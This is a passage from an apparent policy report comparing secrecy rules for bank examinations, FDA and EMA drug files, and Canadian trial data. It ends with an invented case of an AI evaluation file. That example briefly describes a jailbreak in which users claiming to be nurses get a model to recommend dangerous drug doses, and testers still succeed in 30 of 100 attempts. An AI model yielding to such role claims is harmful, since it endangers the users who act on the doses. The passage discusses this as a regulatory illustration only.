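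An outsider who wants confidential supervisory information (CSI) has to show a substantial need that outweighs confidentiality, and the Federal Reserve's own lawyers decide whether it does. The Fed, whose own mistakes were in question, therefore chose whether and when to publish and which documents to release, and a different Board could have kept the whole file secret. The Fed assigned the review to staff who had not supervised the bank and gave them full access to the record, which makes a whitewash less likely. In *While Thorough, Fed Report Refuses To Name Names On SVB Failure*, Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, praised the release of confidential documents but objected that the review did not name the officials responsible.

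### Would publishing findings sooner do more good than harm?

The OCC defends secrecy mainly by arguing that it encourages candor, as in its August bulletin *Bank Supervision* (2026). The release on Silicon Valley Bank was a poor test of this argument. It concerned one bank that had already failed, so managers of healthy banks could still expect their own reports to stay secret.

Supervisors also fear that disclosure would cause runs, and the speed of this one supports that fear. If the November 2021 letter had been public, large depositors might have left at once, and a bank with a fixable problem might have failed sooner. They might instead have left gradually while the bank was stronger, forcing its managers to act. The documents can't show which would have happened.

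Critics reply that secrecy leaves investors uninformed, but the economist Kupiec (2023) told the Senate Banking Committee that the bank's danger was obvious from its call reports, the public financial statements that banks file every quarter. He said the bank was probably insolvent by early March 2023 if its assets were valued at market prices. Investors therefore had the most important numbers without needing an examination report. They didn't know, however, that supervisors had repeatedly criticized the managers and that the problems remained.

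A 1989 law that required supervisors to publish their formal enforcement orders provides broader evidence. In *Observing Enforcement* (2022), Anya Kleymenova and Rimmy Tomy found that supervisors then issued more orders and intervened sooner, which supports the argument for accountability. But uninsured deposits fell at the banks that received orders, especially when newspapers covered them, and troubled banks failed faster. The law took effect during a wave of savings and loan failures, which makes its effects harder to isolate, although the results held when the researchers accounted for this. It also covered only formal orders, which usually come late. Publishing early criticisms could have a larger effect on what examiners were willing to write.

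Congress could get some of the accountability without the risk of a run by reading the files in private. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures and Congressional Oversight* reports that some members have argued that confidentiality hampers their oversight of the banking agencies, and it mentions the safeguards for classified intelligence as a possible model. With that kind of access, a committee could have asked in 2022 why Silicon Valley Bank had not fixed its problems, without the bank's depositors learning of the warnings.

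## What does the US drug regulator keep secret, and until when?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs in the United States, routinely publishes much of its reasoning, usually within weeks of approving a drug. It withholds a large part of the company's data for years longer. Until 2025, it also said very little about drugs it had turned down, unless it later approved them.

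### What a drug company has to hand over

Suppose a company has developed a pill for heart failure. It can't lawfully sell the pill in the United States until the FDA approves it. The company's application must contain full reports of the studies on whether the pill is safe and works, including the ones that failed. The application must also describe the ingredients and the manufacturing process. The FDA usually receives each patient's results, so its statisticians can redo the company's analysis.

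The company must give the FDA this file to sell in the American market, so the FDA, like a bank supervisor and unlike CAISI, doesn't need to offer generous confidentiality terms to get it. The FDA's general disclosure rules, in eCFR's *Public Information*, leave the company little to negotiate. Marking a document "confidential" does not oblige the FDA to treat it that way. Officials can promise confidentiality only through a published regulation, not case by case. The company also can't take its records back, whereas a dam owner can withdraw a report from the critical infrastructure program before officials accept it.

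If the FDA approves the pill, rivals face limits on using the company's trials, even if the results are public. For a new chemical drug, they generally can't use the trials to win approval for a copy for five years. For a biological product such as a vaccine, the period is 12 years.

### How the file opens over time

The FDA's disclosure timetable for drugs is in title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, at section 314.430. In outline it works like this:

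| Stage | What the public can get | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| Under review, and nobody has made the application public | Nothing, not even confirmation that the application exists | The whole file |
| Under review, and the application is public knowledge | At most a summary of selected trial data, if the head of the FDA decides to release one | The rest of the file |
| Approved | The FDA's reviews, a summary of the trial data, correspondence with the company, and side-effect reports without patients' names | Most of the full trial data, manufacturing methods, exact formulas and sales figures |
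| The FDA could lawfully approve a generic copy | The remaining safety and effectiveness data, on request, unless the company shows "extraordinary circumstances" | Manufacturing methods, exact formulas and sales figures |
| Finally refused, or abandoned for good | The same safety and effectiveness data, on the same condition | The same business secrets, for as long as they are still secret |

The FDA's secrecy begins before a company applies to sell a drug. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Availability for public disclosure of data and information in an IND* (2014), the agency also won't reveal that a company has asked to start human trials unless this is already public. Outsiders often know anyway, because a separate law requires companies to register most trials beyond the earliest phase on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and to post summary results there. But in 2020 Nicholas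 DeVito and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that sponsors had posted results on time for only 41% of the trials whose results were due.

The FDA's power to release a summary early is mainly useful when it wants advice. Before deciding on a difficult drug, it may ask a committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence in public, and the summary gives them material to discuss.

Much more becomes public once the FDA approves a drug. A 2007 law requires the agency to post its "action package" for a drug with a new active ingredient within 30 days of approval. The package includes the reviews by the agency's doctors, statisticians and chemists, and it records disagreements among them. Agencies can normally withhold this kind of internal advice under Exemption 5, but Congress chose to make it public for these drugs.

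A cardiologist who doubts the heart failure pill can therefore read a detailed account of its main trial, written by someone who had the full data and no stake in selling it. But the cardiologist can't check that account against the patients' records, most of which stay secret until the law would allow a generic copy. That can take more than a decade.

Under this timetable, the public learned least about drugs that failed. When the FDA decides it can't approve an application as it stands, it sends a complete response letter listing the problems. This refusal isn't final, because the company can fix the problems and apply again, withdraw, or ask for a hearing. The file opens only when nobody will pursue the application any more, or when the FDA has made a final refusal and the company has exhausted its appeals. A company can often keep its file closed by saying it may still pursue the application,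 even if it never does.

### What counts as a trade secret

Section 20.61 of the same title defines two kinds of protected information, which the law firm Finnegan (2022) compares. A trade secret is a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that is used to make a product and directly related to its production. Commercially confidential information (CCI) is a broader category that covers valuable business data of a type that companies customarily keep in strict confidence. The recipe for coating the heart failure pill would be a trade secret, but its trial results could at most be CCI.

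The definition of a trade secret comes from *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1983). The group, a consumer health organization, had asked for studies of artificial lenses that surgeons implant after removing a cataract. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected a definition from tort law that would have covered almost any secret that gave a business an advantage. It held that health and safety data from the studies were not trade secrets, because they had no direct connection with making the lenses. Companies could still claim the data as confidential commercial information, under the competitive-harm test that applied before *Argus Leader*. The FDA later put the court's definition into its own rule.

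The narrow definition of a trade secret leaves room for strict protection. 21 U.S.C. 331(j) makes it a crime to reveal, or use for one's own advantage, a trade secret about a method or process that the FDA has obtained through its drug reviews. A first offense can bring up to a year in prison. Unlike the Trade Secrets Act, the ban also restricts sharing inside the government. The FDA can reveal these secrets to its parent department, to Congress and to courts hearing cases under the drug laws, but generally not to other agencies.

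The FDA can share other confidential records more widely. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) lets it give them to another federal agency if that agency agrees in writing not to pass them on without the FDA's permission. The FTC could receive the pill's trial results on those terms, and the agreement alone would not stop the FTC from using them against the company.

### Two lawsuits over approved products

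In 2016 the FDA approved Exondys 51, a drug made by Sarepta Therapeutics for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. The main trial had only 12 patients. The agency's reviewers doubted that the drug worked, but a senior official overruled them. The FDA posted documents describing the dispute, but when the journalist Charles Seife requested the trial records, it blacked out parts of the study reports.

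Seife lost *Seife v. FDA* (2022), even though the court required the agency to show that commercial harm was foreseeable. The court accepted Sarepta's evidence that competitors working on similar drugs could use the withheld details to speed up their own development. A company with active rivals can therefore meet the harm requirement fairly easily by explaining what those rivals would learn. The court did not ask whether patients or doctors would gain more from disclosure than Sarepta would lose. The Washington appeals court had already refused in 1999 to weigh public benefit against a company's interests under Exemption 4, in a case where Public Citizen sought files on drugs that companies had stopped developing.

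The lawsuit over Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine file was mostly about how quickly the FDA would release it. Before the FDA licenses a vaccine, the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) keeps its file as confidential as a drug's. After licensing, the rule for vaccines is more open than the rule for drugs and makes all the safety and effectiveness data available immediately, unless the company shows extraordinary circumstances. Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency, a group of scientists and doctors, asked for the file in August 2021, a few days after the FDA licensed the vaccine.

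The FDA estimated that the file had at least 329,000 pages, and said it had to check each one for trade secrets and personal details. It offered to release 500 pages a month, which would have taken almost 55 years. The office responsible had ten employees and about 400 other requests to handle. In January 2022, Judge Mark Pittman in Texas ordered the agency to release 55,000 pages a month. He later adjusted the monthly figures, but the release took months rather than decades.

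The vaccine data were officially open from the day of licensing, but the public got them quickly only because someone sued and a judge ordered the agency to release them at 110 times the rate it had offered. Setting a disclosure date does little unless the agency also plans who will do the redactions.

### Publishing the letters that refuse approval

The same problem had stopped an earlier attempt to publish complete response letters. In 2010 an FDA task force proposed publishing each letter when the agency sent it, but the agency didn't act. Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA in President Trump's first term, favored publication but dropped the idea because redacting the letters would have taken too many staff, according to *An Incomplete Response*, a Life Science Leader column by Josh Morrison of the health advocacy group 1Day Sooner. Gottlieb later wrote that industry's objections had never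 been the obstacle.

In the meantime, companies decided what to say about the FDA's refusals to approve their drugs. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 refusal letters with the companies' press releases. The releases mentioned only 93 of the 687 reasons the agency had given, about 14%. Companies announced nothing about almost one letter in five (Bloomberg, 2025). Seven of the letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one of the matching press releases mentioned this.

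On July 10, 2025, the FDA posted more than 200 letters refusing to approve drugs. It had since approved all of those drugs, and many of the letters were already in a public database, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Will Share Rejection Letters Drugmakers Often Conceal* (2025). The agency made a larger change that September, when it published 89 letters for applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. It also promised to release new letters promptly.

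The FDA redacts much of what the letters say about manufacturing but far less of their criticism of clinical trials, and it leaves in the names of the company and the drug, according to Debevoise's *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")* (2026). This roughly matches the 1983 case's distinction between production secrets and health data. In the September letters, the FDA also removed the names of the officials who had signed them and cited Exemption 4, although an official's name is hardly a company's commercial secret. Dickos, Butler and Wicks (2025), in *CRLs Today, (Potential) Lawsuits Tomorrow*, could see no plausible basis for removing the names.

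Companies object that the details of a trial can be as valuable as a manufacturing process. If a rival reads the FDA's criticism of how the heart failure trial measured success, it can choose a better measure and save years. The letters also give only the FDA's side. Dickos and colleagues ask whether officials will write less frankly once they know the public will read every letter. Bank supervisors have the same worry about examination reports.

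### Is the FDA breaking its own rules?

On April 20, 2026, the law firm Covington & Burling filed a petition with the FDA for an unnamed drug company. The firm argued that publishing letters for unapproved drugs violates FOIA, the Trade Secrets Act and the FDA's own regulations, and that the agency had abandoned a decades-old position without explaining why. Its main practical request was that the FDA notify the company concerned before publishing a letter and give it time to contest the redactions, as the agency already does when someone requests confidential records under FOIA. According to BioSpace, the unnamed company wanted ten days.

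The petition's lawyers counted 127 published letters for unapproved applications. *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026) reports that in at least 36 of these cases, nobody had previously disclosed or acknowledged the application. The argument from the FDA's own rules looks very strong for those 36. Section 314.430 and the matching rule for biological products forbid the agency to reveal that such an application exists, and a federal agency has to follow its regulations until it changes them.

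The FDA has a better answer where the application was already public. The regulation bars the release of "data or information" in the application, and the FDA could argue that its criticisms are its own work, not part of that data. But the FDA can hardly criticize a trial without describing it, and the petition identified four letters that had left highly sensitive clinical details visible. *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2025), from the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group that wants the FDA to disclose more, accepted that releasing refusal letters for withdrawn applications might require changing the statute.

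No company had sued the FDA over the letters by late April. Dickos and Butler point out that a public lawsuit would be an awkward way for a company to hide an application.

The FDA paused publication of complete response letters (CRLs) in April, and the government confirmed the pause only in July. Days later the agency released another batch. Fierce Biotech counted 14 letters, while BioCentury's *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing ‘commitment to transparency’* (2026) counted 16. The agency said it had been strengthening its redaction process. *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency also planned to propose a rule in October 2026 that would end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential, but adds that agencies often miss such dates.

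On November 12, Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reported that the FDA appeared to have paused publication of the letters for a second time. Any pause was short. By December 2 the FDA had posted letters it had sent in November to Summit Therapeutics, about a lung cancer drug, and to Capricor Therapeutics, about a Duchenne muscular dystrophy treatment, according to Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*. The agency is publishing refusals again, but a company that receives one can't be sure when the public will see it. Makary, who had asked Congress to write the policy into law, left in May.

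Publication has already had consequences for one company, Corcept Therapeutics. After refusing to approve its drug relacorilant, the FDA published a letter in which it said it had warned Corcept several times to expect significant problems if it applied. Shareholders then brought a class action claiming that Corcept had misrepresented its application, PharmaVoice reports. An AI developer that fears plaintiffs will read its safeguard results could point to this case. The shareholders would reply that they were entitled to know about the warnings before they bought shares.

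### Does secrecy protect innovation or hide harm?

The case for secrecy starts with the cost of trials. The company behind the heart failure pill might spend hundreds of millions of dollars to learn that a certain dose doesn't work. If the FDA publishes that finding, rivals get it for free, and the company may be less willing to try the next risky idea. The worry is most serious for drugs the FDA hasn't approved, because a failed drug doesn't get the years of protection from copies that an approved one does, and the knowledge of why it failed may be the only valuable thing left.

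The FDA says that publishing refusals will help companies avoid approaches that have already failed. The petitioners agree, but they consider that help to competitors the injury. The blogger learninghealthadam, who favors publication, calls this logic strange in *Who Owns the FDA's Thinking?*. The objection makes more sense for the company that paid for the research its competitors would learn from. But secrecy can also harm patients. When a second company runs a trial that the first could have warned would fail, some patients volunteer to take a drug that won't help them. It is hard to test how much investment publication would discourage, because nobody can count the drugs that companies never tried to develop.

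The evidence that hidden results have misled doctors is much firmer. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with what had appeared in medical journals. Researchers had published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA judged positive. They had left 22 of the other 36 unpublished and had published 11 in a way that made the results look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%. The study did not measure harm to patients, and the drugs still did better than placebos overall. But it shows the value of the regulator's published reasoning, because Turner's team found the discrepancy without the companies' full data.

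That correction worked because the FDA had approved the drugs. In 2001 a journal article described the antidepressant paroxetine as effective for depressed teenagers. FDA reviewers concluded in 2002 that the same trial had failed, but the article's readers could not see that conclusion. In 2012 the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, pleaded guilty to promoting the drug for patients under 18, a use the FDA had never approved. Independent researchers who obtained the full trial data reported in 2015 that the drug had been ineffective and that the article had understated suicidal behavior among those who took it. Publishing the FDA's conclusion in 2002 would have been enough to warn doctors, but the researchers needed the patients' records to work out how much harm the article had missed.

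Trial results for an abandoned drug can also reveal risks in similar drugs. In 1980 British researchers tested lorcainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, on about 100 men who had had heart attacks. Nine of the men who took it died, compared with one who took a placebo. The researchers thought the difference might be due to chance, and the manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons. The researchers didn't publish the results until 1993. By then doctors had prescribed similar drugs widely, and a large American trial had found that two of them increased deaths. The researchers wrote that their results might have given an early warning. Publishing one small trial sooner might not have changed medical practice, but the results had little commercial value left to protect once the manufacturer had dropped the drug.

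The FDA has tried once to publish companies' own study reports. In 2018 it invited companies to join a pilot covering up to nine newly approved drugs. Only one company, Janssen, agreed to let the agency publish its reports, and the FDA ended the pilot in 2020. The European and Canadian regulators publish such reports under general policies, without relying on companies to volunteer.

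## Why do the European and Canadian drug regulators publish trial reports?

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses new medicines for the European Union and advises the European Commission, which decides whether companies may sell them. Until 2010 the EMA generally refused to show outsiders the study reports that companies sent it. It now publishes the reports for most new medicines within months of a decision, even if the medicine was rejected. Health Canada made a similar change in 2019.

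The European and Canadian drug regulators began publishing trial reports after researchers had fought for years to see particular ones. Both regulators now assume that most of what a company learns from a trial stops being a business secret once the regulator has made its decision.

### From refusal to publication

On June 29, 2007, Peter Gøtzsche and Anders Jørgensen of the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Copenhagen asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for the clinical study reports and protocols of 15 trials of two anti-obesity drugs, rimonabant and orlistat. A clinical study report is a company's full account of one trial, often thousands of pages long. They thought that published articles gave a biased picture. The EMA refused, citing the manufacturers' commercial interests. It took them three years to get the reports, as they recount in *Opening up data at the European Medicines Agency*.

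They got the reports by complaining to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies but can't give them orders. The ombudsman at the time, Nikiforos Diamandouros, read the reports and concluded that releasing them would not undermine anyone's commercial interests. He recommended that the EMA either release them or give convincing reasons not to. The agency released them, and in December 2010 a new policy on access to its documents took effect. By then rimonabant was off the European market because of its psychiatric side effects, so the reports came too late to help anyone decide whether to take it.

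The dispute over Tamiflu, Roche's influenza drug, drew far more attention because governments had spent heavily on stockpiles, hoping the drug would prevent complications such as pneumonia. In 2009 a Japanese pediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, noticed that a review by Cochrane, a network of researchers who summarize medical evidence, had relied on a company-funded analysis of ten trials for its evidence on complications. Journals had published only two of those trials. The reviewers, who included Tom Jefferson and Peter Doshi, asked Roche for the rest. Roche offered data under a confidentiality agreement, which they declined to sign. In 2011 the EMA gave them the parts of the reports it held, and in 2013, after a public campaign by the medical journal *The BMJ*, Roche handed over the full reports.

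The new review, published in 2014, found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from about 7 days to 6.3. It found no reliable evidence that the drug prevented hospital admissions or serious complications. A 2015 analysis by other researchers, funded indirectly by Roche, was more favorable on both points. Outsiders could hardly have had this argument about Tamiflu without the trial reports, though the reports didn't settle it.

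In October 2014 the EMA adopted Policy 0070, under which it publishes clinical reports without waiting for a request. Its main aims, according to the current version, *European Medicines Agency policy on publication of clinical data for medicinal products* (2019), are public scrutiny and better research. The agency also expects drug development to become more efficient if every company can learn from the others' successes and failures.

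### Two ways to get a report

Under Policy 0043, the older access policy from 2010, anyone may ask for any document the EMA holds, and the agency sends what it can release directly to the requester (Henry-Eude, 2025, *Showcasing EMA's Clinical Data Publication and use by researchers*). The right to ask comes from an EU regulation on public access to documents, roughly the EU's equivalent of FOIA. Policy 0070 adds a public website but doesn't replace this right. People still need Policy 0043 for reports that companies submitted before 2015 and for anything besides clinical reports.

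Anyone who registers on the website can read a report on screen, but people who want to download one must identify themselves and use it only for academic or other noncommercial research. No reader may use a report to seek approval for a drug anywhere in the world, make unfair commercial use of it or try to identify patients. The EMA takes no responsibility for whether readers comply, although the company can enforce the terms under Dutch law. The company would have trouble proving misuse, because a rival's scientist who reads on screen that a certain dose failed can simply avoid that dose.

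### One package from start to finish

Suppose the company with the heart failure pill also applies in Europe. While the EMA's scientific committee is assessing the pill, the agency sends the company a list of the documents it expects to publish, and the company has 14 days to agree or object. The list covers the company's overview and summaries of its evidence, the report on each trial, the trial plans and the statistical methods, but not the manufacturing file.

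The company then prepares a second copy of each document and marks what it wants to hide, using blue boxes for personal details and black boxes for commercially confidential information (CCI). The EMA defines CCI as information that isn't public and whose release may undermine the company's legitimate economic interest, and it presumes that clinical data generally don't qualify. The company therefore has to explain in a table how releasing the details under each black box would hurt it. According to EMA's *Questions and Answers (Q&As) on the External Guidance* (2025), the redacted package for a new drug is due no later than 30 days after the committee's opinion.

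Some details do qualify as CCI. If the heart failure trial also measured kidney function because the company hoped to test the pill against kidney disease next, a rival could work out the plan from that measurement, perhaps before the company had enough data to file a patent. The EMA might let the company hide the measurement, but the pill's effect on heart failure would stay visible. The agency's list of possible CCI also includes the specifications of laboratory tests the company developed and private advice from regulators outside the EU.

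EMA staff check each proposed redaction and tell the company which ones they accept. They refuse to hide anything that is already public, including in the agency's own assessment report, and they reject vague justifications. The company then sends a final version that reflects their conclusions. According to EMA's *Clinical data publication*, the agency aims to publish it 60 days after the Commission's decision, or within 150 days of the company withdrawing its application. A company that is about to reapply can ask for a delay.

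The EMA waits for the decision before publishing trial reports because it wants to protect its deliberations from outside pressure, and it thinks that reason no longer applies once the decision is made. If the EMA refuses to hide a passage and the company still objects, the company can ask the EU's General Court for an interim order. The EMA then publishes a version with the disputed passages hidden and replaces it once the court has ruled on that request, so the company doesn't lose a secret before a judge has considered it.

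### How much companies manage to hide

Companies end up hiding very little on commercial grounds. The table combines the EMA's figures for its first year of publication (Quigley, *EMA Clinical Data Publication (CDP)*) with those for COVID-19 vaccines and treatments (Quigley, *Policy 0070 relaunch*, 2023). A procedure here is one application, for instance to sell a new drug or add a new use.

| | October 2016 to October 2017 | COVID-19 products |
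|---|---|---|
| Procedures published | 54 | 46 |
| Procedures where the company proposed CCI redactions | 28 | 7 |
| Procedures where the EMA accepted any | 19 | 3 |
| Pages with accepted CCI redactions | 134 of 1,308,244 | 21 of 206,771 |

In both columns, the affected pages make up about 0.01% of the total. In the first year, the EMA accepted 24% of the individual redactions companies proposed.

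These figures show how strictly the EMA applies its definition, but they don't show that the other 99.99% of pages are worthless to a competitor. They also leave out the blue boxes and everything that was never on the list for publication. Companies have also adapted to the policy. Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy* reports that a senior official at the drug company Janssen advised that it was safest to keep confidential information out of the reports in the first place. This may partly explain why companies asked for redactions in more than half of the early procedures but in fewer than one in six of the COVID-19 ones, though pandemic products are hardly typical. If companies move useful details out of their reports, readers lose those details with no redaction to mark the gap.

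Reviewing every redaction also takes work for both the regulator and the company. EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, suggested that the EMA accept companies' own redactions of commercially confidential information at first, and review them only when someone requested the document under Policy 0043. The EMA still reviews the redactions before publication.

### The gap after 2018, and the data that stay closed

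In December 2018, two years after the first reports appeared, the EMA suspended publication, along with other work, because Brexit required it to move from London to Amsterdam. It published reports on COVID-19 products from 2020, but otherwise resumed only for drugs with new active substances that its committee gave an opinion on from September 2023. In May 2025 it widened the program to all new applications, new versions of existing medicines and major new uses, but excluded generic drugs and biosimilars, which are near-copies of biological medicines.

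The EMA said it had no plan to collect packages for medicines approved during the suspension, so a researcher who wants the trial reports for a drug approved in 2020 will usually have to request them. An agency that publishes under its own policy can stop when money or staff run short, much as the FDA paused publishing its refusal letters.

The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, which has applied since January 2022, is legislation and so is harder to set aside. It makes the company responsible for publishing the reports of trials the regulation covers. According to the law firm Bristows, the company must do so within 30 days after the authorization decision or the withdrawal of the application.

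Neither regulator publishes patient-level data, the records of each person in a trial. The EMA planned to address these in a second phase of Policy 0070, but worried that people could identify patients by linking a trial's records to other databases. In a small trial for a rare disease, an age, a country and an unusual side effect might be enough to identify someone. Certara, which sells services to drug developers, says the 2025 expansion was originally meant to include patient-level data.

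Health Canada's *Public Release of Clinical Information* (2019) gives a more practical objection to publishing patient-level records, which is that making them anonymous takes considerable resources and removes much of their research value. Without these records, readers of the published reports can check a company's reasoning but usually can't redo its calculations from the start, as the FDA's statisticians can. The 2015 Tamiflu analysis depended on such records.

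### Can a company claim a whole report?

Some companies argued that the EMA shouldn't review reports line by line, because the entire report was confidential. A competitor of PTC Therapeutics had asked the EMA for the report of a trial of Translarna, PTC's drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. A competitor of MSD Animal Health had asked for toxicology reports on one of MSD's veterinary drugs. In November 2015 the EMA decided to release the reports with some redactions. PTC and MSD sued, lost in the General Court in 2018 and appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

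Gerard Hogan, the Advocate General in both cases, sided with the companies in September 2019 in an independent opinion that didn't bind the court. He started from the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which requires governments to protect trial data from disclosure unless those governments take steps against unfair commercial use. EU law stops a company from relying on a rival's trials for some years, but the company could take a released report to a regulator outside the EU without such a rule. Hogan concluded that trial reports should be presumed confidential, though he added that the EMA didn't have to rely on the presumption. Kelly and Ewert (2019) summarize the opinion in *Clinical Trial Data Are Presumptively Confidential, Opines EU Advocate General*. They work for Covington, which represented both companies and later filed the petition against the FDA's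 letters.

More than 30 organizations signed an open letter warning against any weakening of the EMA's policy. On January 22, 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected both appeals. Its press release, *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020), explains that an EU body may presume that a category of documents is confidential, but can always examine each document instead. A company that objects must point to specific passages and explain what the data are and how their release could realistically harm it, not just raise a general worry about misuse.

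PTC also had not given the EMA these explanations before the agency decided, and the witness statements it produced later could not make up for that. But a company that prepares its case properly has less to prove than this suggests. *Highest European Court Confirms No Presumption of Confidentiality Over Documents* (2020), by Sidley, another law firm, points out that the harm doesn't have to be "serious".

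In Europe, a company that met the *Argus Leader* test would also have to explain how disclosure would harm it. But the court only allowed the EMA to release the reports and did not require it to. Under the rulings, a more cautious agency could still adopt the presumption of confidentiality that PTC wanted.

Hogan's worry about other countries also deserved a fuller answer. The EMA's terms of use forbid readers of its website from submitting a report to a foreign regulator, but a company would still have to discover a breach and then sue.

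### Canada and the researcher who wouldn't sign

Canada's Parliament passed Vanessa's Law in 2014, named after Vanessa Young, a teenager who died in 2000 after taking a stomach drug. The law lets the health minister disclose a company's confidential business information to someone who works to protect or promote health, if the disclosure serves that purpose. In early 2016, Peter Doshi, who worked on the Tamiflu review, used the law to request data on three human papillomavirus vaccines and two influenza drugs.

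After months of correspondence, Health Canada agreed that Doshi met both conditions but insisted that he sign a confidentiality agreement. He refused, and the agency rejected his requests, according to his side's account in BMJ's *Precedent pushing practice* (2018). Signing would have defeated much of the purpose of his requests, because a researcher who finds that a published trial is misleading needs to show other people the evidence.

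In July 2018 Canada's Federal Court ruled for Doshi in *Doshi v. Canada (Attorney General)*. It held that a blanket demand for confidentiality was unreasonable because Vanessa's Law was meant to make clinical trials more transparent. Officials had applied a standing policy without weighing the competing interests in his case, and the court ordered them to grant his request. The reasoning seems to let officials require a confidentiality undertaking if they have weighed those interests and can defend the result.

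By then Health Canada was already drafting a broader rule, which took effect in March 2019. Under Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Food and Drug Regulations (Public Release of Clinical Information)* (2019), clinical trial information "ceases to be confidential business information" when the regulator approves a drug or the company's application finally fails. The change is automatic and doesn't depend on whether the information still has commercial value. Two kinds of information stay protected:

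- data that the company did not use to support the application, such as early results on another disease
- descriptions of tests or methods that only that company uses, although not the results they produce

The minister may release everything else without telling the company or asking for its consent. In practice, Health Canada invites the company to propose redactions, makes the final decision and aims to publish within 120 days of starting the process. The rule also covers drugs approved before 2019, whose reports Health Canada releases on request. If it covered only later approvals, Canadians would have had no access to data on most of the drugs they were taking.

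Companies wanted the reports on failed applications to stay secret. Health Canada replied that it had reviewed those applications too, and that the public should be able to see how. Some companies also warned that outsiders might reanalyze the data badly and mislead patients. Health Canada answered that other scientists could criticize a bad reanalysis as they would any other paper. Researchers objected to both exceptions and noted that the first went further than the EMA's policy.

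The two regulators have since begun a pilot in which one reviews the redactions for a drug that both are assessing, and both then publish the result. This means a company doesn't have to argue over the same redaction twice.

### Did rivals gain, and did anyone stay away?

Nobody appears to have measured whether publication has kept a drug out of Europe or Canada. Companies have kept applying for approval, but this is weak evidence that they don't mind publication, because a company that avoided the EMA would give up a market of about 450 million people. An AI developer can decline voluntary testing and still sell its model.

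Competitors clearly want the reports, since they requested the documents in the PTC and MSD cases. They also seem to use the website. X7CPR's *First EMA publication on the results of transparency policy*, a company blog's summary of the EMA's first-year report, says that most users worked in the drug industry and only 14% were academics. Some industry users may have wanted to see how other companies prepared their redactions. Others were presumably studying a rival's trials, which the EMA would count partly as a success. There is no good estimate of how much this second group gained.

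In its first year, the website had 3,641 users, who downloaded documents 80,537 times. In 2022, when the EMA was publishing only COVID-19 data, users downloaded documents 57,428 times. That is steady use for such technical documents, but download counts don't show whether anyone found an error or changed a treatment. The best-known reanalysis, of Tamiflu, used reports that researchers had obtained from the EMA and Roche before the website existed.

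## What would happen to the same AI evaluation file under each regime?

The following example is invented. On March 1 a developer gives a government AI institute four things:

- access to an unreleased model, through the developer's own servers
- a report on a safeguard weakness: the model recommends dangerous drug doses to users who claim to be nurses
- the first of its monthly reports of AI acceleration data
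- a memo in which its lawyers assess the risks of releasing the model

The developer thinks it has fixed the weakness. On March 30 the institute writes an assessment calling the fix inadequate, because its testers still got dangerous doses in 30 of 100 attempts. The developer releases the model on April 15.

A journalist requests the whole file under FOIA on May 1. On September 1 a user who took a dangerous dose sues the developer in an American court. In October the FTC, which is investigating whether the developer misled customers about safety, asks the institute for the file.

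None of the four regimes was written for AI models, so this example applies their rules by analogy. For the PCII rules, the example assumes that AI models count as critical infrastructure and that the developer has completed the required paperwork. For the bank rules, the developer stands in for a bank and the institute for its supervisor. For the drug rules, the model stands in for a drug, the weakness report for a trial report, and April 15 for the day the regulator approves the drug.

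### If the PCII rules applied

The weakness report qualifies easily, because the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations covers security testing and risk evaluation. The lawyers' memo probably qualifies where it discusses how the safeguards might fail, but its discussion of the chance of losing a lawsuit less clearly qualifies.

The AI acceleration data probably don't qualify. The figures are secret, but they must also relate to the model's security, and the pace of the developer's research doesn't. The regulation also protects material "reasonably necessary to explain" protected information or put it in context. That might cover a figure quoted in the weakness report but is unlikely to cover a monthly series. The developer could withdraw the figures before the final decision, or leave them with the institute and rely on Exemption 4.

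The institute never held a copy of the model, so it has none to release. The journalist can't get the weakness report or the protected parts of the memo either. The model's release on April 15 doesn't change this, because PCII status depends on whether the information was public when the developer submitted it. If the developer described the weakness in its launch documents, the institute's copy of the report would stay secret, but anyone could use the published description under the U.S. Code.

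The assessment is harder to classify. Passages that repeat the weakness report are PCII. But the Act protects information that someone "voluntarily submitted", and the testers found the 30 failures themselves. The developer could argue that it submitted the model's answers too, because they came from its servers. If that argument failed, the institute would need another FOIA exemption to withhold the passages about the failures. It might still refuse to release anything that named the developer, since the Act also protects a submitter's identity.

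In the lawsuit, the user can't use the institute's copy of the weakness report without the developer's written consent. As in the dam example, it is unsettled whether the user can demand the developer's own copy, because the regulation bars this but the statute seems to allow it. The developer can also choose to consent when the report helps its case, for instance by showing that it acted quickly. The lawyers' memo stays privileged because submitting it doesn't waive the privilege.

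The result could differ if investors sued under the securities laws. Under the U.S. Code, a statement that accompanied an offer to sell shares does not count as voluntarily submitted in such a suit. A developer that put its acceleration figures in a prospectus could not use the Act to keep them out of the lawsuit.

The FTC can't use the developer's submission in its investigation unless both the developer and the program manager consent in writing. But it can use its own legal powers to demand the same documents from the developer. The developer may discuss its submission and the assessment freely.

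### If the bank rules applied

The journalist gets nothing, because Exemption 8 covers the developer's documents, the test transcripts and the assessment. The institute therefore doesn't have to work out who wrote what. No current rule sets a date for release. Under the OCC's proposal, the institute would generally release records on request once the records were 25 years old.

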